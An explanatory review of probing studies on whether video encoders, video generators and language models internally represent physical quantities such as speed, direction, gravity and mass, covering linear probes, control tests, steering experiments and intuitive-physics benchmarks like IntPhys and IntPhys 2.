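# Do Learned World Models Represent Physical Quantities More Reliably Than Social Concepts?

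## What it means for a model to represent something

A world model is a learned system whose internal states capture enough of how an environment works to predict what happens next. Some proposals for safe AI would use one to check an AI system's planned actions against a written safety rule. This only works if the model tracks the things the rule mentions, such as force for "Keep the force below 50 newtons", or what people believe and what others intend them to believe for "Do not deceive anyone". Force has a unit and an instrument that measures it, while deception has neither, so one might expect learned models to represent physical quantities more reliably than social concepts. Researchers study whether they do by examining the numbers inside the models.

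### Layers, activations and three kinds of model

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the numbers passed between layers, called activations, change. Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which split their input into tokens (fragments of words for text, small blocks of space and time for video) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Every layer adds its output to this list, so the activations at a given depth equal the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers up to that point have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). One version of the video generator Wan, which Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Invisible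 Hand of Physics*, has 30 layers and 1,536 numbers per token.

These numbers are unlabeled, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed weightings of all the numbers in the list. If the model represents a concept as a direction, the weighted sum rises and falls with the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that models represent concepts as directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions, so failing to find a direction does not prove that the concept is missing.

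Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of model. One is the video encoder, which turns video into activations and doesn't generate anything. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two families of video encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the internal representation of hidden or future patches of video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels.

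A diffusion video generator starts from noise and removes it step by step. It works on a latent, a compressed version of the clip that a companion network produces. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed such models using simulated clips in which they knew every speed and force of gravity. They added a chosen amount of noise, ran the generator for a single step and recorded its activations.

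A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, so anything it represents about forces or beliefs comes from writing. Some experiments also use small dynamics models, which are networks that predict the next state of a simulated pendulum or wave.

### How a linear probe works

The standard tool for reading a concept out of activations is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the model, runs many labelled examples through it, records the activations, and trains a much simpler model to predict the labels from them.

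For a quantity such as speed, the simple model is usually ridge regression. The probe predicts w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. Training picks the w and b that make the squared errors small, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters, because a probe with 1,536 weights and 200 training clips could otherwise match any labels at all. The score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe predicts on clips it has not seen:

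R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

In an invented example, a model has only two activations, and a probe has learned the weights 2 and −1 and the constant 0.5. Four held-out clips show a ball rolling at different speeds.

| Clip | Activations | Probe's prediction | True speed (m/s) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1 | 0.04 |
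| B | (1.0, 0.7) | 1.8 | 2 | 0.04 |
| C | (1.6, 0.4) | 3.3 | 3 | 0.09 |
| D | (2.0, 0.8) | 3.7 | 4 | 0.09 |

The squared errors add up to 0.26. The true speeds have a mean of 2.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 5. So R² is 1 − 0.26/5, or about 0.95. Guessing 2.5 every time would give an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse gets a negative R².

For a yes/no concept, such as whether a character in a story holds a false belief, the probe computes the same kind of weighted sum and predicts yes when the sum passes a threshold. The score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right. How good a given accuracy is depends on how common each answer is. If half of the stories contain a false belief, 90% is far above the 50% that guessing would give, but if 80% of them do, it is only 10 points above the score of a probe that always predicts yes.

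In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) warns that a good score by itself supports much less than people tend to conclude from it. The probe may have memorised its training labels, or the input may have revealed the answer. The probe may also fail when the scene changes, or it may find information that the model doesn't use. Each possibility needs its own test, with a control.

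### Decodable

A concept is decodable when a probe can predict it from the model's activations. The basic control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels, so that each clip is paired with another clip's speed. Any success that remains has nothing to do with the concept. When Kneifl and colleagues did this, R² averaged −0.056, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, as it should be with shuffled labels.

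In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's score on the real task is therefore little evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on the random one. This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% shows that they memorise too, and they miss information that a model stores nonlinearly.

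### Beyond the input

A clip of a rolling ball already contains the ball's speed, and a story that ends with "she was furious" contains the emotion, so a probe on the activations may pick up only what was in the input. The control is a second probe on the input itself, using the pixels or the noised latent for video and word counts, which ignore word order, for text. If a probe on word counts does as well as one on the activations, there is no sign that the model has inferred anything. Belinkov lists a related control, a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and reports that a probe can read a good deal of information even from random features.

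A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot hold more information about the input's content than the input does. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, under a mild assumption, a language model's internal representation of a sentence contains exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A network can, however, make that information easier to extract.

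How large that gain looks depends on how carefully the researcher probes the input. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) tested the latents that Wan receives as input, using matched pairs of clips that show a possible and an impossible event. Every linear readout of the latents picked the possible clip only 50 to 55% of the time. But a readout given the size of the change between consecutive frames, region by region, was right 78% of the time, so the input did contain the information. A fair comparison therefore tunes the input and activation probes with equal care. An even better method, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed in *Conditional probing*, is to give one probe both the input and the activations and measure how much the activations add.

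### In new conditions

Every serious probing study scores its probes on held-out examples, but studies vary widely in how strictly they separate these from the training examples. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) used the least strict form of separation, putting all clips from one video on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the video.

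A more demanding test changes the scene. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes on a ball rolling across a wooden floor, then tested them with a checkerboard floor, a soda can in place of the ball, and a side view. The equivalent for text is new wording, characters and plots. A probe that detects false beliefs only in stories about a marble in a basket may have learned details of those stories rather than false belief in general. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites studies in which highly accurate probes turned out to exploit the format of the task.

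In their main transfer test, Kneifl and colleagues kept each probe's direction fixed but used ten clips from the new scene to reset its scale and zero point. That is reasonable for testing whether the direction carries over to the new scene, but enforcing a safety limit of 50 newtons also requires an accurate scale and zero point. A probe that ranks forces perfectly but reads 30 newtons when the true force is 60 would let the robot exceed the limit.

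### Used

A probe may decode a concept that the model doesn't use. As Belinkov observes, the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe's score is calculated without the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) does this by overwriting the part of one input's activations that lies along the probe's direction with the value from a second input, the donor, and then running the rest of the network. In the invented example above, suppose clip A receives clip D's value. The probe reads 1.2 for A and 3.7 for D, and the smallest change that raises A's reading to 3.7 is to add (1.0, −0.5). A's activations become (1.5, −0.2), and everything the probe ignores stays the same. If the model now predicts that the ball will travel as far as a fast ball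 would, it uses the speed that the probe found. If the prediction doesn't change, the model doesn't use that speed, even though the probe can decode it.

Liao and Cao take many donor-target pairs and correlate the change in the output with the difference in the quantity between donor and target. A correlation near 0 means the model does not use the quantity, and one near 1 means it does. As a control, they repeat the procedure with a random direction, since almost any disturbance of the activations will change the output.

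Steering is similar to overwriting but cruder. Researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, at a chosen strength, and check whether the output changes to match. Kneifl and colleagues steered generators that were about to produce a ball rolling left. Adding the probe's direction for "right" reversed some of the balls, while adding the direction for "left", as a control, reversed none.

Probes can find information that a model does not use and miss information that it does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but swapping those tokens for others did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In *Linear Representations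 of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes often recovered a word's broader category from the language model Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. Liao and Cao report a similar gap between what probes can read and what the model uses for energy, in models that predict physical motion.

Neither a failed nor a successful intervention is conclusive. If a model holds several copies of a quantity, overwriting one understates how much the model uses that quantity, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. A successful intervention may work through an unintended route, and Barez and colleagues advise treating it as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

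Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of representation should include use. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that ties representing to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. On that view, a successful probe is already strong evidence of representation. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compares with its own, also require that the system uses the information and that it could in principle get the matter wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that use is always relative to a task, so a definition built on it loses generality. That relativity is not a problem for a safety rule, because the rule depends on whether the concept drives particular predictions, such as where the robot's arm will be in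 half a second.

### Where the correct answer comes from

Each of these scores compares a probe's output with a label, and labels for physical quantities come from different sources than labels for social concepts. In *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) distinguish objective states that follow natural laws, such as velocity and mass, from subjective, context-dependent ones, such as beliefs, intentions and emotions. A simulator can supply the speed of a ball to any precision, but no instrument can directly measure an intention.

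Researchers get social labels in two ways. They can write a story that determines the label. For example, if Anna leaves the room before someone moves the marble out of the basket, she still believes it is in the basket. Or they can ask people to judge, but then disagreement among the raters limits how well any probe can score. A perfect score therefore means that the probe agrees with the story's writer or the average rater, which is a weaker result than agreeing with a measured force.

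Most of the physical evidence comes from models of video and motion, while most of the evidence on beliefs and intentions comes from language models, so a difference in scores may reflect the kind of model as much as the kind of concept.

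## Motion and impossible events in video encoders

A video encoder outputs only activations, so researchers can't ask it whether an event is possible. Instead, they have borrowed a test used with infants, who also can't answer questions, and more recently they have begun to probe the encoders directly.

### The violation-of-expectation test

Developmental psychologists show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of which breaks a physical law. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. If the infant looks longer at the second scene, psychologists take this as a sign that the infant expected the ball to go on existing.

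With a model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, in this way. V-JEPA has an encoder f and a predictor p, which fills in the representation of parts of the video that the encoder has not seen. The surprise at time t is

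S(t) = ‖p(f(past frames)) − g(future frames)‖₁

Here g is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that computes the actual representation of the future frames, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. Garrido and colleagues averaged S over each clip and counted a pair as correct when the impossible clip had the higher average. The model isn't trained on the task, so it can't learn the answers from labels, as a probe can.

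The IntPhys benchmark uses simulated scenes to test whether a model expects objects to keep existing when hidden (permanence), keep their shape and move along continuous paths. Its videos come in groups of four. For example, a group might show a ball rolling down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changing course or rolling straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing course is possible only with it. This grouping prevents a model from scoring well simply because it finds one of the two movements harder to predict. Such a model would get half of the pairs right, which is no better than guessing. InfLevel uses real footage and tests permanence, gravity and solidity, the principle that one object cannot pass through another. GRASP, which is simulated, covers more principles, including support, inertia and collisions.

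V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks stayed near 50%, and VideoMAE-v2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly higher. Scores varied widely by principle. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA reached 98.1% for support (58.4% for untrained networks) and 74.9% for gravity (55.3%), but it was not significantly better than untrained networks for solidity, collisions or constant colour. On InfLevel it beat them only on permanence, although the gravity and solidity tests there depend on an earlier event, and the model's memory of a few seconds is too short to retain it. These are all best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the highest score for each principle.

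Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder successor with 1,416 photorealistic videos. It tests permanence, constant shape, continuity and solidity. Objects stay out of sight for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. Scores fell sharply:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
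| VideoMAE-v2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2, even though they had to judge videos one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Bordes and colleagues name memory as a likely cause of the drop in the models' performance. The videos last about ten seconds, and the models usually process 16 to 32 frames at once. A model may therefore fail even if it has learned that hidden objects persist, because the frames that showed the object are no longer in its input.

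### What a model's surprise responds to

Prediction error rises whenever a video is hard to predict, and broken physics is only one reason for that. Garrido and colleagues' results show how little it contributes. In the permanence videos of IntPhys, the average prediction error, or surprise, was 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones, a smaller difference than the variation among clips of the same kind. Comparing matched pairs cancels most of this variation, but a monitor watching a single live video has no matched pair. Using the highest surprise in each clip instead of the average was better at separating single impossible videos from possible ones.

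Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on clips of a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both at the platform and at the gap, even though the ball should stop at the platform. The error therefore depended on the ball's movement, not on whether anything supported it. A single error threshold, set on separate clips, flagged about 69% of the possible clips in a new set as impossible. In other simulated videos, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while repeating a single frame usually raised it, even though a still picture breaks no physical law.

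The groups of four in IntPhys rule out a preference for one movement as the explanation for V-JEPA's 98% score. The score seems to reflect real sensitivity to permanence, shape and continuity in simple scenes, but that sensitivity does not extend to every principle. Hristov and colleagues' scenes depend on support and solidity, and solidity was already one of V-JEPA's weak points.

A video model can be scored as detecting an impossible event because of prediction error in an unrelated part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on footage from cameras worn by young children, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of possible and impossible clips. In 24 of those pairs,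 only the local error was higher for the impossible clip, so averaging over the whole picture hid a correct response. In the other 19, only the overall error was higher, so the model was marked correct for a difference unrelated to the violation. The effect on accuracy depended on the model. For continuity, when only the error at the violation counted, accuracy fell from about 80% to 54% for a model trained on similar footage but rose from about 68% to 73% for the large V-JEPA.

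### Where speed and direction become readable

Surprise is a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show which quantities the activations contain or at which layers. To find out, Joseph and colleagues trained probes on every layer of VideoMAE-v2 and of three sizes of V-JEPA 2.

The first experiment used linear probes to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stays near 50% in the early layers, then jumps to between 85 and 95% about one third of the way through the network. It peaks in the middle third and declines towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 shows a similar jump even though its prediction error barely separates possible from impossible clips, so a probe can decode information that prediction error does not reflect. Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 show no reliable jump. Probes that detect shuffled frames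 improve at the same depth, but probes for image classification and object counting do not, which links the jump to tasks that depend on the order of events.

To study exact quantities, Joseph and colleagues simulated a single ball filmed from directly above. One set of 392 clips combines eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and seven starting positions. There is no friction, so the ball rolls in a straight line at constant speed for two thirds of a second. In a second set of 280 clips, a constant force accelerates the ball from rest.

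Speed and the size of the acceleration can be read from V-JEPA 2's earliest layers, while direction can be read reliably only from a third of the way through the model. The early result for speed is weak evidence that the model has inferred anything, because its smallest unit of input already spans two frames. With one ball and a fixed camera, the change between two frames is nearly enough to determine the speed.

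Direction is harder to read. In the early layers, each patch of the picture contains only part of the information, tied to the patch's location. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, single patches start to contain enough information for a probe to read direction from one patch alone. From about that depth, a probe trained on one half of the picture also works on the other half, so the reading holds under at least one change of conditions.

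Motion is much harder to decode in busier scenes. Joseph and colleagues probed for the velocity of individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos with several colliding objects. Direction again emerged at about the same depth, but the R² for velocity stayed below 0.4 even for the objects that were easiest to read, compared with 0.97 for direction in the single-ball videos.

Results on IntPhys 2 are also weaker, and they depend heavily on the probe. Hristov and colleagues' linear probes distinguished possible from impossible clips with 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAE-v2, while a probe on simple pixel statistics scored 50.0%. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used a stricter score, which counts a group of four videos as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones. Random ranking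 would succeed one time in six. Their linear probes succeeded on 31 to 51% of groups. A more powerful probe, which processes the patches as a sequence instead of averaging them, reached 66.0% with V-JEPA 2 and 73.9% with the original VideoMAE. This probe did worst on a video generator, whereas *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that generators and encoders perform about equally on the same benchmark. Punzo and colleagues also found that the best layer ranged from the middle of the network to the last, so the peak in the middle third may be specific to the simpler videos of IntPhys.

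### Five predictions of a physics engine

One theory in cognitive science holds that people understand physical events by running something like the physics engine of a video game. Such an engine stores a few variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and uses them for every prediction. The rival theory is that people rely on separate rules and shortcuts for different situations. Joseph and colleagues turned the first theory into five predictions about the inside of a video encoder, and none of them held:

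| If the encoder worked like a physics engine | What Joseph and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| It would first compute velocity and derive acceleration from it | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity |
| It would store velocity as a horizontal and a vertical part | Speed and direction fit the encoder's organisation better |
| It would use the same motion variables for different tasks | The codes for direction and for possible versus impossible events are nearly orthogonal |
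| Each variable would take up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions |
| An object's motion would be readable only at particular patches | After the one-third mark, direction is readable from patches across the picture |

The acceleration result is the easiest to explain away. In the second set of clips, every ball starts from rest, so one that accelerates harder also travels further and faster. A probe could use either difference to read acceleration early, even if the encoder doesn't represent acceleration itself.

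The claim about shared variables matters most to the search for a single, general velocity variable. Joseph and colleagues measured how much of the space spanned by the weights of their possible-versus-impossible probes lies inside the space spanned by the weights of their motion-direction probes. Beyond the early layers, the motion-direction space usually took up between 66 and 136 of V-JEPA 2's 1,024 dimensions. A random space of that size would give an overlap of 6 to 13%, and the measured overlap was 7 to 13%. For speed, the overlap was about 3% or less, which is also what chance would give.

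Joseph and colleagues' measurement doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the encoder does not reuse motion direction when it separates possible from impossible events. A ball that suddenly reverses is impossible whichever way it was rolling, so the label depends on a change of direction and has no linear relation to direction itself. A network could use motion direction to compute whether an event is possible, and the probes for the two could still point in unrelated directions in activation space.

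Their experiments on attention, which moves information between patches in a transformer, give the claim some further support. When they blocked attention between patches close together in time, in layers about a third of the way through the network, accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while R² for direction fell only from 0.97 to 0.83. When they blocked attention between patches close in both space and time, R² for direction fell to 0.14, while IntPhys accuracy fell only to 61.7%. Image classification hardly changed in either case. Both abilities therefore rely on local attention in these layers, but blocking it can damage one much more than the other.

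### Steering direction and plausibility

Joseph and colleagues counted the dimensions that encode motion direction by training a probe, removing the dimensions it used from the activations, and repeating this with a new probe until motion direction was no longer readable. One-third of the way through the encoder, it was still readable after they removed 40 to 50 dimensions, and near the output after they removed up to 80. Removing about 20 dimensions was enough to make the distinction between possible and impossible events unreadable.

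This redundancy makes direction hard to change. Joseph and colleagues tried to edit the model's activations for clips of balls rolling in all eight directions so that each would read as 90 degrees, and they checked the result with a new probe trained on separate clips. Before the edit, the new probe's reading was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Editing along one to five of the original probes left it more than 50 degrees off, while editing along 20 brought it to within 11.9 degrees. The new probe is a good control because it shows that the edit changed more than what the original probes measure, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction. Showing that would require running the edited activations through the model's predictor and finding that the predicted ball rolls the new way.

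*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that plausibility was much easier to steer in the small encoder VideoMAE-base. Alam trained a linear probe to recognise impossible IntPhys clips, then added the probe's weights to the activations as a steering direction. At a strength of 5, the estimated probability that a clip was impossible went to 1 for every clip, and at −5 it went to 0.

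However, the "judgement" that changed was the output of the probe at layer 5. A probe computes w·h + b, so adding a positive multiple of w to h raises its output no matter what the model has learned. Adding the direction after layer 5 changed nothing, because the probe's output had already been computed. Adding it in an earlier layer did work, which shows that the change survives the layers in between, but the test did not measure any prediction by VideoMAE. The probe was also weak. Its accuracy peaked at 70.1% and was already 69.8% in the first layer, so most of its success probably rests on simple visual cues. This weakness may also explain why Alam estimates that plausibility takes up only two or three dimensions, against Joseph and colleagues' 20, since a probe that starts at 70% can lose little accuracy before it reaches chance.

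Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, did measure the effect on predictions, though in small models that take the positions and velocities of objects as input instead of video. They suppressed the directions from which a probe could read contact between objects. This worsened predictions around collisions more than suppressing control directions did, so these models use the contact information that the probe can read. The same test for object permanence, with objects hidden from view, gave mixed results.

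### Reading one reusable variable

A linear probe can read a quantity just as easily when it is spread over dozens of dimensions, because the probe combines all the activations anyway. In the ball videos, it reads direction almost perfectly. Having many copies of a quantity may even make the reading more robust, but it also makes the quantity harder to correct.

Task-specific coding is a bigger problem for a safety check. A physics engine uses a single velocity for each object in every prediction about that object, so verifying the velocity verifies an input to all of those predictions. In an encoder with separate codes, a probe might read a robot arm's speed correctly while the model's prediction of whether the arm will hit someone depends on a different code, with its own errors. Each kind of prediction therefore needs its own test of what it uses.

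The units are a more practical problem. Joseph and colleagues' labels give speed in pixels per frame, from a camera that is always ten metres above the floor. If the camera were closer, a ball moving at the same speed would cross more pixels per frame. A limit in metres per second would need either a probe that works across camera positions or a separate measurement of distance.

Distributed codes may also result from training on video. Joseph and colleagues point to a transformer trained instead on simulations of physical equations, in which a few directions are enough to steer recognisable physical effects.

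### Plausibility lost between vision and language

Many AI systems that answer questions about video consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a language model. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) asked several of these systems whether the events in GRASP videos were plausible. None got more than 54% right overall, compared with about 80% for people. Yet the paper's probes of the open models' vision encoders reached 85.0% for the largest InternVL 2.5, 80.2% for a small LLaVA-OneVision and 70.8% for a mid-sized Qwen 2.5 VL.

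In all nine open models, plausibility was easier to decode from the vision encoder than from the last layer of the language model, even when the prompt spelled out what would count as a violation. Probes on that last layer still beat chance, but the models' answers hardly reflected plausibility. The models had little trouble with simpler questions. The largest Qwen model averaged 99.7% on the colour, shape and movement of objects, so the connection between vision and language worked for basic properties.

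The 85% probably overstates what the encoders infer about physics. The probes had a hidden layer, which helps them pick up incidental patterns, and GRASP has only 16 kinds of scene, all of which could appear in both training and testing. Garrido and colleagues also found that untrained networks could exploit accidental cues in GRASP. On IntPhys 2, probes did no better than chance on the vision encoders or the language models, so the language model had no plausibility information to lose. The systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may connect vision and language better. The gap still shows that probing one component reveals little about what the whole system will do.

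### Whether video alone is enough

V-JEPA 2 scored close to chance on IntPhys 2 despite training on more than a million hours of video. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether the kind of video was the problem. Infants learn about object permanence within their first year from far less visual input, so the researchers trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same evaluation, V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, a VideoMAE trained on the same children's footage scored 53%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%.

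Su and colleagues suggest that something other than video is missing, since neither the amount nor the kind of video made much difference. They propose adding records of actions and movement to the training data. Children push, drop and grasp things, and can compare their actions with what they then saw. Sound is another candidate for what is missing. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a set of paired clips in which telling possible events from impossible ones requires both sight and hearing.

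The evidence for this is weak because every model scores between 50 and 54%, so the benchmark cannot show which kind of training helps. On the original IntPhys, the kind of video mattered a great deal. A model that Garrido and colleagues trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every principle, while one trained on clips of people handling objects scored close to chance. The amount of training also differed. Garrido and colleagues replayed the 128 hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, whereas Xu and Cai estimate that the model trained on the children's footage had processed about 260 hours. Xu and Cai's own model processed about 1,500 hours of similar footage and did only slightly better than chance on IntPhys, which could be due to either the kind of video or the amount of training.

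Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take actions as input. Giving a model the wrong action raised its prediction error, so all three use the action to predict what happens next. Changing the colours in the scene also raised the error, although the physical situation stayed the same.

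## Gravity, momentum and mass in video generators

Unlike a video encoder, a video generator produces video, so researchers can compare the physical quantities they decode inside it with the physics of the clips it makes. So far, the decoded quantities have been much more accurate than the physics in the clips.

### From noise to video

A diffusion video generator makes a clip in four steps:

1. It starts from random numbers in the shape of a latent, the compressed version of a clip. For the generator Wan 2.1, a clip of 81 frames corresponds to 21 latent frames, each an eighth as high and as wide as the picture.
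2. It cuts the latent into tokens, about 33,000 for a Wan clip, and passes them through a transformer. Every token can draw on every other, so the model works on the whole clip at once.
3. The transformer's output, v, gives the direction in which to change the latent, and the sampler takes a small step that way: z(t + Δ) = z(t) + Δ · v(z(t), t). Here z is the latent, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean video). Steps 2 and 3 repeat dozens of times.
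4. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

Researchers can record activations at any layer during any of these passes, but a clip that the model is still generating has no labels, such as the measured speed of a ball. For probing studies, they therefore start from finished clips with known labels and turn them back into noisy latents. Kneifl and colleagues add random noise, while Esmati and colleagues, in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, run the sampler backwards.

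### Gravity inside three generators

Kneifl and colleagues probed Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which have 5 to 14 billion parameters. They simulated 200 clips for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying in an arc under gravity that varies between clips. They paired each ridge probe with one trained on the model's input, which consists of the noised latent and the clean first frame.

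The table gives R², averaged over ten layers, when clip and noise are equally strong. The margin over the input probe is in brackets. The approach angle is the angle between the two balls' paths before they collide.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
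| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
| Approach angle | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |
| Total momentum | 0.74 (+0.24) | 0.76 (+0.54) | 0.58 (−0.01) |
| Mass of a rolling ball | 0.96 (+0.68) | 0.90 (+0.54) | 0.94 (+0.37) |

Probes recover speed nearly as well from the input as from the activations. For gravity and launch angle, the activation probes scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than the input probes in all three models, even at the lowest noise level tested. The activation probes clearly failed only on the approach angle in Open-Sora. They could not recover it at any useful level, and on the cleanest inputs they did slightly worse than the input probe.

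At the highest noise level, the noise is 10,000 times as powerful as the clip, and the input probe does no better than chance. But the activations of Wan and CogVideoX already reveal how the ball is rolling. A still frame doesn't show which way a ball is going, so the transformer must be using faint traces of the clip that remain in the noise.

The transformers' margin over the input probe is good evidence that they make gravity easier to read, but not that they add information missing from their input, as Kneifl and colleagues conclude. A clean latent contains the ball's whole path, and gravity can be inferred from the curve of that path. The input probe does not recover it because it works on an average over the frames, which discards most of the path. A probe that followed the ball from frame to frame would probably do far better.

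The gravity labels also cover a narrow range, from 0.14 to 0.26 m/s², which is less than 3% of Earth's 9.81. Gravity was set this low to keep the ball in the air for the whole clip. The probes therefore distinguish one slow arc from another, and their scores don't show how well they would do under Earth's gravity.

### Mass that follows from size

The probes predict mass with an R² of 0.90 to 0.96, but they could do this from the ball's radius alone. Every ball in these simulations has the same density, so its mass depends only on its radius, which the probes predict with an R² of 0.95 to 0.99. Kneifl and colleagues deliberately kept the density constant, because a video of a rolling ball would otherwise give no clue to its mass.

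The same problem affects momentum and kinetic energy, which both depend on mass. In the collision clips, the magnitude of total momentum correlates with total kinetic energy at 0.85, and both correlate with total mass at more than 0.7. A probe can score well on any of the three by reading a mixture of object size and speed.

A fairer test of mass could use clips of collisions between equally large balls with different densities. When two balls collide, the lighter one changes its velocity more, and the ratio of the two changes gives the ratio of the masses. The clips would therefore contain information about mass that the balls' appearance does not reveal. Without such clips, the high scores are evidence about size rather than mass.

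### Readings from one or two percent of the tokens

The scores in the table come from a disk of tokens around each object, 1.5 times as wide as the object. The disk contains only 1 to 2% of all tokens, but for the single-ball scenarios it works much better than an average over the whole picture, which is mostly background. For gravity in Wan, R² is 0.92 with the disk and 0.13 with the whole-picture average.

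The simulator supplies the ball's position for placing the disk, which may make the probe's task easier. A token's activations can carry its location in the picture, so choosing tokens along the ball's path may reveal part of that path to the probe. To check this, Kneifl and colleagues placed a disk of the same size on the opposite side of the picture and moved it along the mirror image of the path. The tokens in this disk still carried some information about direction, though substantially less than those in the disk on the ball. In real video, a separate tracker would have to find the object first, and its errors would add to the probe's.

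The activations for the disk at a single moment contain information from other moments. Gravity changes the disk's velocity, so a single frame can't show it. Probes predict gravity with an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 from a single latent frame, which covers several frames of the clip, and with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 from the activations at the same moment.

Probes can also recover the speeds after a collision from activations for the frames before it. In Wan, these probes reach 80% of the R² of probes that use activations from after the collision. This doesn't establish that the model predicts the speeds, because it also receives the later frames in noisy form, and attention can pass information from them to earlier frames. A test of prediction would have to withhold the frames after the collision.

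### New scenes

Kneifl and colleagues got a median R² of 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX in new scenes, after resetting the scale and zero point, compared with 0.98 in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, the median fell from 0.84 to 0.30. The side view was the hardest change, with R² for speed dropping to 0.54 in Wan and 0.47 in CogVideoX.

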